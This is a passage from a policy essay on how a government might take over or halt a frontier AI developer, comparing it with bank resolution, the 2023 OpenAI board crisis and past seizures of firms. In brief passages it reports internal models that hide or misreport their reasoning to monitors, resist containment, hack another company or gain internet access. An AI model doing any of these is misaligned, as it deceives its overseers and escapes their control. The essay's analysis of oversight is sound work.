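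Some of a developer's customers need uninterrupted service. A hospital that uses an AI model to summarize patient records needs it to work on Monday morning, just as SVB's customers needed their deposits. Somebody has to keep the servers running, fix security flaws and block misuse, but a developer could do all of this for a while without its best researchers.

In one respect, a developer's customers are easier to protect than a bank's. A depositor whose bank closes may lose savings, but a company that buys access to a model can usually switch to a competitor, though adapting and testing its software may take weeks or months. A temporary operator could prevent most of the disruption by keeping an old model available for six months, even if the developer fell behind the frontier.

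### Five days at OpenAI in 2023

The best evidence of what a developer's staff can do when they object comes from OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. The company's president, Greg Brockman, quit in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then announced that both men would lead its new AI research team, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

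By Monday morning about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The number passed 700 by the afternoon (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*) and reached 747 out of 770, or 97% of the staff, by the end of the day (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, whom Fortune (2023) described as the suspected ringleader of the dismissal.

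Three directors were still holding out that night. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the directors who had dismissed him would leave the board. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive but gave way within five days of using it, while the FDIC's retention offer to SVB's staff ran for 45 days.

It is harder to say how many people would have left. The letter, as quoted in B99.9 FM's *600 employees of OpenAI protest ouster of ex-CEO Sam Altman*, said that its signatories "may choose to resign", so signing it did not commit anyone to leaving. Not signing might also have been awkward once most colleagues had signed. The staff had powerful allies in OpenAI's investors, who were trying to bring Altman back at the same time, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.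 A government would probably have been less vulnerable to investor pressure than three directors were.

The threat was credible because the staff had somewhere else to work. In their letter, they said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, according to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so the staff could have resumed similar work fairly quickly. A state that took over one developer and left its competitors alone would face the same problem. If it restricted the dangerous work at every company, employees could still resign, but they would have to go abroad or do different work.

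The force of the threat also depended on what the board wanted. In their letter, employees accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A government that wanted to run OpenAI would have had to negotiate, but one that only wanted to halt dangerous work could have accepted 747 resignations, though it would have had to secure the weights first.

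### How a seized developer might fall behind

Hallard (2026), in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that a government could win every legal battle with a developer and still end up with a second-rate company. Hallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, makes the argument through a thought experiment. It starts from a real dispute in February 2026, when the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service. The rest is invented, although Hallard thinks its mechanisms are real.

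Developing a frontier model depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully write down. Hallard says that nobody has a reliable recipe for such a model, and that experiments often succeed or fail for reasons their designers don't understand. A few researchers with good judgment can therefore make a large difference. Many of them are already rich and care more about the mission and the work than about another million dollars. Meta hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 Hallard still didn't count it among the leading developers. So the $5 billion retention offer looks less promising, because many of the people it is meant for can easily afford to refuse it.

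In the story, the government forces Anthropic to produce a version of its model that no longer refuses certain military requests. Decline then follows in stages:

1. Employees work less hard. They stay late less often and write memos to protect themselves, and the new version takes twice as long as it normally would.
2. Three or four crucial people leave within a month, starting with researchers who work on making models safe. Their colleagues lose time reorganizing and learning unfamiliar systems.
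3. Investors notice the departures and the political risk. The company's valuation falls, and it struggles to raise the money it has promised to spend on computing power.
4. The government guarantees those commitments to prevent a wider financial shock. In return it demands board seats, more reporting and more secret work, which requires security clearances that divide the staff.
5. Employees who joined for the money leave because their shares have lost value. Customers leave as well, and the company loses the usage data that helped it improve its models.

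The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier, and competitors at home or abroad have taken the lead.

The first two stages seem likely if the state wants the company to keep advancing. Officials can check whether researchers have come to work, but can't easily tell whether they are trying hard to solve a difficult problem. If experiments are as unpredictable as Hallard says, new managers would also struggle to tell deliberate slowness from bad luck.

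The loss of funding is less certain. According to Hallard, the Department of War later labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The export controls on Fable 5 led to a separate clash in June. The company still completed its huge share sale in November. Public conflict with the government evidently didn't keep investors away, although officials had not forced Anthropic to retrain a model or give up board seats. The state could also supply the missing money after a takeover. Hallard replies that the frontier depends more on talent and speed than on money, and that public funding usually comes with audits and reports that slow the work.

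Hallard's story is also about gradual pressure, which gives people months to become discouraged and find other jobs. A takeover modeled on bank resolution would happen over a weekend. That would leave less time for morale and staffing to decline beforehand, but the shock might make more people resign at once, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do.

### When decline doesn't matter

If the state wants to halt dangerous work, a company that has fallen behind the frontier is close to what it wanted. The staff departures that ruin the takeover in Hallard's story would make it easier to keep the work halted at that company. But they would improve public safety less if the same researchers then built the same model for a competitor.

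Early departures by safety researchers could be a problem even for a halt, because they are often the people who know how a model misbehaves and what its safeguards miss. An authority that planned only to store the weights could perhaps manage without them, but one that wanted to study the model or keep a version in service would badly need their knowledge.

The state might also be content with a model that is good but no longer the best. Hallard accepts that reliability matters more than the latest capabilities for many military uses, while cyberwarfare and some kinds of planning depend on small advantages. Hallard estimates that a model seized today would fall behind the best commercial models within three months, and that within a year it might be worse than what skilled hobbyists can run themselves. A government that seized a developer to get ahead of a foreign rival would therefore need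 the developer's researchers almost immediately.

### If AI does the research

Hallard concedes that employees may lose much of their power as developers automate their own work. Support and finance jobs would probably go first, followed by software engineering. The best researchers might keep their influence longer, and Hallard doesn't know whether their work can be automated. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. If it came to depend on 15 executives supervising automated research, it would look more like a defense contractor, and the government has decades of experience with those. Hallard thinks the government may do best to wait until then.

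AI can already do some research at the highest level. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, recounts that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Deciding which expensive training run to attempt is different, because nobody can check the answer in advance as they can check a proof. But if models take over most of the engineering, a new owner will need far fewer people to cooperate.

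A government that relied on automated research might easily take over the company but be unable to control its models. Officials would need the models to work for them, and in Hallard's story Claude refuses some of the government's requests because of how Anthropic trained it. Officials would also have fewer people to ask when something went wrong. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them.

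Advocates of a halt also have reason not to wait until a developer no longer needs most of its researchers, because by then its models may already be capable of the harm the takeover was supposed to prevent.

### Employees who might help

The staff won't necessarily oppose the state. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, but others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and researchers feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

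Both companies say they are responding. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Employees with these worries could help an authority by explaining what a model did in tests, pointing out copies of the weights that a filed plan had left out, and operating the halt system. A halt needs only a few willing people, so it could succeed even if most of their colleagues opposed it.

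But two dozen anonymous sources can't tell us what most of the staff think, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a journalist. Staff can also think a model is too dangerous to release without wanting the government to take over the company. Some of the people Mills describes want to keep the strongest models inside the companies, which would leave executives in sole control of them. And in 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff took Altman's side after his dismissal, which reports at the time linked partly to a disagreement about how fast to commercialize AI and how to limit the harm.

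Whether worried employees help will probably depend on what the state wants to do with the models. A researcher who thinks training should stop might gladly help officials stop it. If officials then restarted training for the military, the same researcher could be among the first to leave.

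## When to step in and when to leave

Even if some of the staff are willing to help, an authority has to decide when to act. That decision is fairly easy when a bank is failing. SVB couldn't make its payments on a Friday and would have faced more withdrawals on Monday. The bank would have ended with or without a takeover, so officials had little reason to wait for more evidence.

### The ladder of capital ratios

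A bank that loses money slowly has no such deadline, so Congress created one after the thrift failures of the 1980s. Under a 1991 law on "prompt corrective action", regulators must sort banks into five groups by how much capital they have and take stronger measures at each step down. They check several ratios, the simplest of which is capital divided by total assets.

| Group | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
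|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | Must file a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Regulators can make it sell shares, merge or replace its managers, and it needs approval to pay senior bonuses |
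| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must normally appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

Tangible equity leaves out items such as goodwill, which would fetch little in a liquidation. A bank with assets of 100 and tangible equity of 5 falls to the lowest step after losing a little over 3, while it still owns more than it owes. Congress wanted regulators to act while some of the owners' money was left to absorb further losses.

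Regulators can depart from the 90-day rule if they explain in writing why another approach would work better and the FDIC agrees, but they have to review that decision every 90 days. After roughly a year, they must appoint a receiver unless the bank is solvent and improving and they certify that it is viable.

The ladder has not made regulators act promptly. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that every bank that had gone down the ladder since 2008 and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to their size, these banks cost the fund about as much as failed banks that never went down the ladder. Capital falls late, because a bank often records a loss on a loan long after the borrower gets into trouble.

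SVB still counted as well capitalized when its depositors ran and forced regulators to close it. Accounting rules let a bank value bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it plans to hold them until they mature. Bonds valued this way made up over 40% of SVB's assets, and more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the law professor Jeffery Zhang in *Too Scared to Use* (2026). Supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own April 2023 review found that SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings and that officials hadn't made it fix its problems quickly enough.

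### Powers that officials are afraid to use

Zhang's main argument in *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation* is that once the date arrives, officials will nearly always choose a familiar bailout over a tool that nobody has tried. Dodd-Frank gave them two new tools for the largest financial groups, the living will and a Title II power that lets the FDIC take over a group's parent company and fund it during a wind-down. According to Zhang, both were still unused fifteen years later. In a panic, officials can't tell whether the trouble will stay at one bank, wealthy creditors are demanding a rescue, and a mistake could put millions of people out of work.

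SVB is weaker evidence for this than Zhang suggests. The bank's living will proposed selling it whole or in parts, and the FDIC sold most of it within weeks using its ordinary receivership power. Title II doesn't apply to insured banks, as the banking-law specialist Wilmarth pointed out in American Banker. It could have covered SVB's parent company, but Wilmarth suspects that officials didn't use it because they didn't want to borrow from the Treasury during a fight over the federal debt ceiling. The parent instead went into a separate bankruptcy, where its creditors could bring the claim over its deposits that the FDIC is still fighting.

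Credit Suisse fits the argument better. A year before it collapsed, the Swiss regulator FINMA called the bank's emergency plans "effective and ready to implement". The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, later found that the Swiss could have carried out a resolution. Zhang also thinks the panic was confined to Credit Suisse, which is the situation the plan was meant for.

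The authorities instead arranged for UBS to buy the bank. The Swiss National Bank made about $108 billion of funding available, and the government promised to cover up to $10 billion of losses. Credit Suisse's shareholders got no vote, and when its directors objected to the terms, officials threatened to remove them. So the Swiss were willing to override the owners, but they avoided resolution because they didn't know whether imposing losses on investors would spread the panic, whether customers would trust a restructured bank, or whether the mechanics would work.

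Zhang's remedy is to let officials practice on failures that wouldn't endanger the economy. Congress could do this by lowering the threshold for the Dodd-Frank procedure from $250 billion of assets to perhaps $25 billion. Experience seems to help. The Federal Reserve took nine months to set up six emergency lending programs in the 2007–08 crisis, but set up thirteen in two months during the COVID-19 pandemic. An authority for AI might similarly practice on small developers that ran out of money. It would learn how to find and secure model weights, but little about handling rich owners who want to keep their company.

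If officials hesitate when a bank is certain to fail by Monday, they will probably hesitate more over a company that is doing well. The downsides of a takeover are immediate and visible. If no disaster follows, critics can say there was never going to be one, and the official who ordered the takeover can't prove them wrong. When the US government became worried about Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the kind of choice Zhang would expect and used export controls, a tool it had applied to AI chips for years.

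### A company with no deadline

Anthropic's finances show how little pressure there is to step in by a particular date. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz calculated from the company's filing that it had about $131 billion on hand before its share sale, enough to cover quarterly losses of that size for more than fifty years. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, so it does depend on growth or new investors. But those bills fall due over years, and nothing in its finances resembles SVB's missed payments.

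The share price isn't a useful warning sign either. A bank's shares usually fall as trouble approaches, which alerts supervisors and depositors. If a developer announces that its models have begun to speed up its own research, investors may expect higher profits, while safety officials see a greater chance of losing control. Anthropic sold its shares less than a month after outside evaluators reported such an acceleration, and the price then rose by more than 40% within weeks. Many things could explain that rise, but the report clearly didn't drive investors away.

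### Bank-style buffers for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) tries to build the missing ladder. It proposes three measures, borrowing from Basel III, the international standards that require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. The measures apply to models that developers use internally, often before anyone outside has seen them.

The first is "effective compute-at-risk", which multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1. One is how independently the model can act, and the other is how many systems and users it can reach. A model with a compute score of 100, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.05 scores 4. If its developer then connects it to most of the company's research systems, raising its reach to 0.5, it scores 40, although the model itself hasn't changed.

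The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has good access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours through the ordinary public interface count as 200, while 300 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 300. The third measure scores how consistently the model follows its safety rules under pressure.

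A developer would face tighter controls if its model had a high compute-at-risk score, little testing or erratic behavior, much as a riskier bank must hold a larger capital buffer. These controls could include cutting the model off from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment or bringing in independent auditors. Recent averages would set the normal level of control, partly to make gaming harder, but a single alarming test result could tighten the controls at once.

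Mehta lists four places where the comparison with banking breaks down:

- Capability isn't a quantity on a balance sheet, so no accounting identity lets an auditor check it.
- No market continuously reprices a developer's risk.
- AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years, which leaves supervisors less time to think.
- Nobody can act as lender of last resort. A central bank can flood the financial system with cash, but no equivalent remedy exists once a dangerous AI system has spread.

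The first of these is the most serious problem for a takeover trigger. If a bank's assets are 100 and its debts are 98, its capital is 2, and an examiner who disagrees has to point to a particular asset or debt. But two experts could score a model's autonomy at 0.4 and 0.8 without either making a mistake anyone could identify, and the second score would double the result. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables, audits and confidence intervals, and accepts that the numbers would need testing in exercises before anyone relied on them.

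Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and widely used systems in the industry. That may be sensible for comparing developers, but if every company's models became twice as autonomous, their autonomy scores would stay the same. A takeover trigger needs a fixed threshold, like the one in the 2% rule.

The proposal also stops short of a takeover, since its strictest measures restrict what a developer may do with a model but leave the company with its owners. Mehta provides most of the ladder's upper steps, but a legislature would still have to decide what belongs at the bottom.

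### What officials would need to see

Most of the evidence for any such trigger is inside the company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic unusually closely between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff did the work without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on computing power, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models. They did not try out the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

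Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that one index of test scores gave a figure of 1.9, but that other reasonable analyses of it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

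Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a fair reason, since helping them do so is unlikely to make AI safer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents access for outside evaluators as a substitute for publication. But METR had access only because Anthropic allowed it, whereas a bank examiner has a legal right to see a bank's books.

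A takeover threshold can fall within the range of uncertainty in the measurement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. Anthropic acknowledged in a confidential version that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. If the law had set the trigger at 2, control of a company worth more than a trillion dollars could have depended on a difference of 0.03.

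Evidence that a developer has crossed a threshold can also arrive late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had sixteen weeks earlier, on 15 July, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so a takeover in July based on the threshold alone would have been a mistake.

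Later that month, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers acceleration that the company observes or expects, and Anthropic said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

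Banking law also allows officials to act on forecasts, as they did with Franklin Savings. But that forecast came from the regulator, while this one came from the company, which risked little by making it at the time. If such a statement could lead to a takeover, the company's lawyers would probably stop anyone from writing it down. Officials would therefore need to make their own forecast, and they would need the raw data to do so. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would at least make access compulsory.

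OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 suggest a different trigger, based on incidents. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training after its models had hacked another company. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of them had gained limited internet access, as OpenAI later described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Whether a model got online is much closer to whether a bank missed a payment than an estimated rate of progress is, because it can be checked in logs.

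But nobody can tell from an incident how bad the next one would be. OpenAI stopped work after both and resumed when its own managers were satisfied. A sensible law might allow an immediate halt and an inspection after an incident, but require further evidence for a takeover, perhaps repeated escapes or proof that managers had restarted training without fixing the cause. An authority would need the logs from every large training run and the date each new model became available to employees. Brinsa singles out that date as especially useful because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it.

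### How likely must a disaster be?

No reading of the logs will make a catastrophe certain, so officials have to decide how much probability is enough. Let p be the chance of a disaster without a takeover, H the harm it would do, r the share of that expected harm that the takeover would prevent, and C the cost of the takeover. On average a takeover prevents harm worth prH, so it is worthwhile if

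**p > C / (rH)**

Suppose the takeover would destroy the whole value of a developer worth $0.9 trillion, a disaster would cost $50 trillion, and the takeover would prevent half of the expected harm. The bar is 0.9 / (0.5 × 50), or 3.6%. It moves a great deal with each input:

| Case | C ($tn) | H ($tn) | r | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 50 | 0.5 | 3.6% |
| Two-thirds of the company's value survives | 0.3 | 50 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
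| Company worth $2.2 trillion | 2.2 | 50 | 0.5 | 8.8% |
| Smaller disaster | 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Larger disaster | 0.9 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.36% |
| Takeover prevents little | 0.9 | 50 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Takeover prevents nearly everything | 0.9 | 50 | 0.9 | 2% |

C is the value society loses, which differs from the compensation the state pays. If the state pays $900 billion for a company that keeps working just as well, taxpayers are poorer and shareholders richer, but C is close to zero. Officials with a budget may still count the whole payment as a cost, and so set the threshold for stepping in too high.

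Nobody knows p to within a few percentage points. METR could only place Anthropic's rate of progress at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and the chance of a disaster is far harder to measure. If informed estimates run from 1% to 10%, they fall on both sides of the 3.6% bar in the starting case. The state has more influence over C and r, and it can improve both by preparing. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the bar to 2%, even if nobody learns more about the model.

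A takeover can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the risk is 5% without a takeover, and a takeover cuts the risk from the developer's own work to 1%. But suppose it also creates an 18% chance that an angry employee leaks the weights, the earlier estimate for 20 people who could each copy them. If a leak would lead to disaster 30% of the time, it adds 5.4 percentage points. The total risk is now about 6.4%, so r is roughly −0.28 and the takeover makes things worse, however frightening the model is. If the authority could cut the chance of a leak to 5%, the total would be 2.5% and r would be 0.5. A takeover could also backfire if the best researchers joined a less careful rival, or if the government put the model to a more dangerous use than its owners had.

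A cheaper measure may prevent most of the harm that a takeover would. If an order to halt training would cost $50 billion and prevent 30% of the expected harm, it would be justified at any probability above about 0.33%. The takeover then has to be judged on what it adds, which is preventing another 20% of the harm for another $850 billion. That raises the probability needed to justify it from 3.6% to 8.5%. The case for a full takeover is strongest when a halt wouldn't work, for example because the weights are about to be stolen or the managers would ignore the order.

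The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. If p is 5% over the next year, spread evenly, each month's delay costs about $104 billion in expected harm that a takeover could have prevented. A mistaken takeover would cost $900 billion, so waiting a month is reasonable if there is more than about a 12% chance that the new evidence will show the takeover to be unnecessary. The same may be true in each later month, so an official could delay for a year and have a respectable reason each time. If AI progress is speeding up, the later months are also more dangerous. The 90-day rule has exceptions, but it at least makes bank regulators put their reasons in writing.

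### Twenty-four hours in court

Title II of Dodd-Frank shows how fast a court can approve a takeover. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC normally have to recommend it, each by a two-thirds vote of its board, and the Treasury secretary then decides in consultation with the president. If the company's directors don't consent, the secretary takes the case to the federal district court in Washington, under seal. If the judge doesn't rule within 24 hours, the government wins automatically. The company can appeal, but the takeover goes ahead in the meantime.

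The judge may consider only whether the Treasury secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that the company is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of default, a condition accountants can document. Congress left officials to predict whether the company's failure would threaten the financial system.

The only reason to take over a financially sound AI developer is the harm it is predicted to cause. If a legislature copied Title II but removed the question about default, the judge would have nothing to check. If it asked the judge to review the danger instead, 24 hours would be far too short for a question that METR studied for eleven weeks, with Anthropic's help, and could still answer only with a wide range.

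A sound developer could also make a better constitutional argument than a failing bank can. The Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts deciding how much process is due have weighed what the owner stands to lose, how likely officials are to make a mistake that a fuller hearing would prevent, and how much the government needs to act quickly. A failed bank's shareholders lose little, and officials can easily verify its cash balance, whereas a developer's owners could lose $900 billion because of a disputed forecast. They could add that winning in court later wouldn't undo the damage, because a company returned after six months may have lost its researchers and its lead.

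The government might still need to act very quickly, and courts do let officials seize property before a hearing in real emergencies. One compromise would split the decision. Within 24 hours, a judge could approve a temporary order to stop training and lock down the weights. The state would then have to prove its case at a full hearing, perhaps a month later, before it replaced the managers or ran the company. A temporary halt does much less harm than a takeover, so weaker evidence could justify it. The owners would also have less to complain about if the government was wrong.

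### Getting out again

Bank takeovers usually have a time limit. A Title II receivership can last three years, or up to five with extensions, and US law limits bridge banks to a similar period. Conservatorship is riskier in this respect because it has no fixed end. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still under federal control seventeen years after their takeover.

Selling a failed bank usually solves the problem that closed it, because a buyer with enough capital makes the deposits safe. But if an authority took over a developer because its model could help people make biological weapons, the model could still do so after a sale. A new owner helps only if the old one was the problem, for instance because it neglected security or ignored orders.

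There would be few possible buyers. A company that could afford $900 billion and knew how to run frontier models would most likely be a rival developer or one of its large investors. A rival would get the weights, the chips and any researchers who had stayed. If four leading developers each controlled a quarter of the industry's computing power, selling one to another would give the buyer half. One strong company might feel less pressure to rush than two competing ones, which would help if racing causes much of the danger. But it would also have fewer competitors to expose its mistakes, or to serve customers if officials had to shut it down.

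Switzerland accepted a similar concentration when it sold Credit Suisse to UBS. The authorities waived competition law, and the combined bank had a balance sheet about twice the size of the Swiss economy. Zhang thinks the country now has no chance of rescuing its resolution system, because UBS is the only large bank left and officials have nothing to practice on. Under the rule above, a merged developer worth $1.8 trillion would have a takeover bar of 7.2%, twice that of either company alone, unless the merger also increased the harm the developer could do.

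A wind-down avoids creating a giant company. The authority could erase or lock away the dangerous model, keep older products running until customers had switched, and sell the equipment. But the developers still in business would probably bid the most for the chips, and they could hire the staff as well. Unless the authority restricted who could buy the data centers and what buyers could train there, it would help competitors rebuild what it had just closed.

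The third way out is to return the company to its owners once they have fixed the problem. This limits what the state has to pay, and it works well when the problem is bad security, because engineers can test whether the repairs work. It works much less well when a model evades its controls, because officials would have to decide that the model was now safe based on the same disputed evidence that made it hard to choose a date for the takeover. A law would also have to say what happens if they never reach that decision. Otherwise the state could keep control by default while the owners waited indefinitely for a company that was falling further behind.

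## Seizures of working firms whose owners objected

Governments have also seized working companies whose owners objected. These seizures seem closer to the takeover of an AI developer than a bank failure is, because the owners usually had a lot to lose and could go to court or refuse to cooperate. In most cases, officials also had no missed payment to help them decide when to act.

In each of the four seizures below, officials wanted the business to keep running, and nobody thought its ordinary products were dangerous. The cases are therefore good evidence of how owners, managers and courts respond to a seizure, but they offer little guidance on halting dangerous work. The nearest precedents for halting such work are two clashes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026, neither of which was a takeover.

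### Montgomery Ward, 1944

Montgomery Ward was one of the largest retailers in the United States, and it was profitable. It sold clothes, furniture and farm equipment by mail and through more than 600 stores. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and President Roosevelt's government. In early 1944 the National War Labor Board, which settled labor disputes during the war, told the company to extend its expired union contract in Chicago until a vote could show whether most workers still wanted the union. Avery refused, the workers went on strike, and on 25 April Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to take over the Chicago operations.

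Avery wouldn't leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out to the street. The government withdrew on 9 May, the day the union won its vote. Avery went on defying the Board, and in late December Roosevelt sent the Army into the company's properties in seven cities. This time the Army stayed for almost ten months. The Army held only part of the company, and Avery's executives gave it as little help as they could.

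Roosevelt relied on a 1943 law that let him seize plants, mines and facilities equipped for production if a labor dispute threatened the war effort. Whether a department store "produces" anything is debatable. A district judge ruled in January 1945 that it doesn't, but let the Army keep the properties during the appeal. In June an appeals court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but dismissed it as moot after the Army returned the properties in October.

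Soldiers could remove Avery, the chairman, in minutes, but the owners never got a final answer on whether the seizure was legal. Avery ran the company for another decade. It lost ground to Sears after the war, mainly because he refused to open new stores, so the Army's occupation doesn't seem to have done much lasting damage. Unlike a retailer's stock and buildings, a frontier model might lose most of its value during a ten-month occupation.

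### The steel mills, 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the American steelworkers' union was about to strike. The steel companies would not accept the pay rise that a federal board had recommended unless the government allowed them a larger price increase than it wanted. On 8 April, hours before the strike was due, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman could have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law, but he argued that this would be pointless because the union had already held off for longer than that.

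Little changed at the mills, where the companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. The owners could have sought compensation later, as Pewee Coal did, but they wanted their mills back, and their lawyers went to a judge's home the night of the seizure. The case reached the Supreme Court within weeks. While the justices considered it, they barred Sawyer from changing wages without the companies' agreement, so he could keep the mills open but couldn't settle the dispute.

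On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it hadn't met them. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes. Black held that Truman's constitutional roles as chief executive and commander in chief didn't let him take over private businesses at home to keep them producing.

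Judges today rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. He put the steel seizure in the last group.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, thought a president had to be able to keep essential production going in an emergency until Congress could act. Truman had reported the seizure to Congress the next day and offered to follow its wishes, and Congress had done nothing. In an AI emergency, a president might well believe there are only days to act while Congress still hasn't decided anything. The majority answered that Congress's silence doesn't give the president the power to seize a firm.

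A president who seized a frontier developer without a new statute would therefore be in a weak position. The Defense Production Act of 1950 included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A surviving law lets the president take over a plant that refuses a priority order for the armed forces. Its purpose is to get military supplies delivered, so it would be an awkward basis for stopping a company from making something.

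But *Youngstown* leaves Congress free to authorize takeovers. Black called its power to adopt such policies "beyond question", including the power to take private property for public use. Congress could choose the trigger, the authority and the form of court review, within the constitutional limits on compensation and due process. This is probably the best legal argument for settling the rules in advance, as bank resolution does, because a government that improvises a takeover in a crisis may lose in court within two months, and may have driven away the researchers by then.

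Truman returned the mills at once, and the workers went on strike for 53 days. They won most of the raise the federal board had recommended.

### Nexperia, from September 2025

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips in enormous quantities. Every modern car contains hundreds of them. The company was profitable, with sales of about $2 billion a year. Its owner was Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive.

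On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act to bar Nexperia for up to a year from moving its assets, technology or staff, or making other major changes, without his permission. No minister had used the 1952 law in this way before. Wingtech kept its shares. Karremans said he had evidence of serious mismanagement and feared that Europe would lose the company's know-how and production.

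The next day, three of Nexperia's senior executives asked the Enterprise Chamber, a specialized business court in Amsterdam, to step in. One complaint was that Zhang, the chief executive, had made Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from another company he owned. The court suspended him immediately. After a hearing on 6 October, it kept him suspended, appointed an outside director with a deciding vote, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator. Within a week, Wingtech had lost control of a profitable technology company, with help from part of that company's management. This was much closer to the speed of a bank resolution than the seizures of 1944 and 1952 were.

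The Dutch authorities controlled only the parts of Nexperia that were within reach of Dutch law. Nexperia sent about 70% of its chips to China for packaging, the step that makes them usable. On 4 October China's government banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The Chinese subsidiary told its employees that they didn't have to follow orders from the head office in Nijmegen, and the head office stopped sending it wafers. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to halt some lines.

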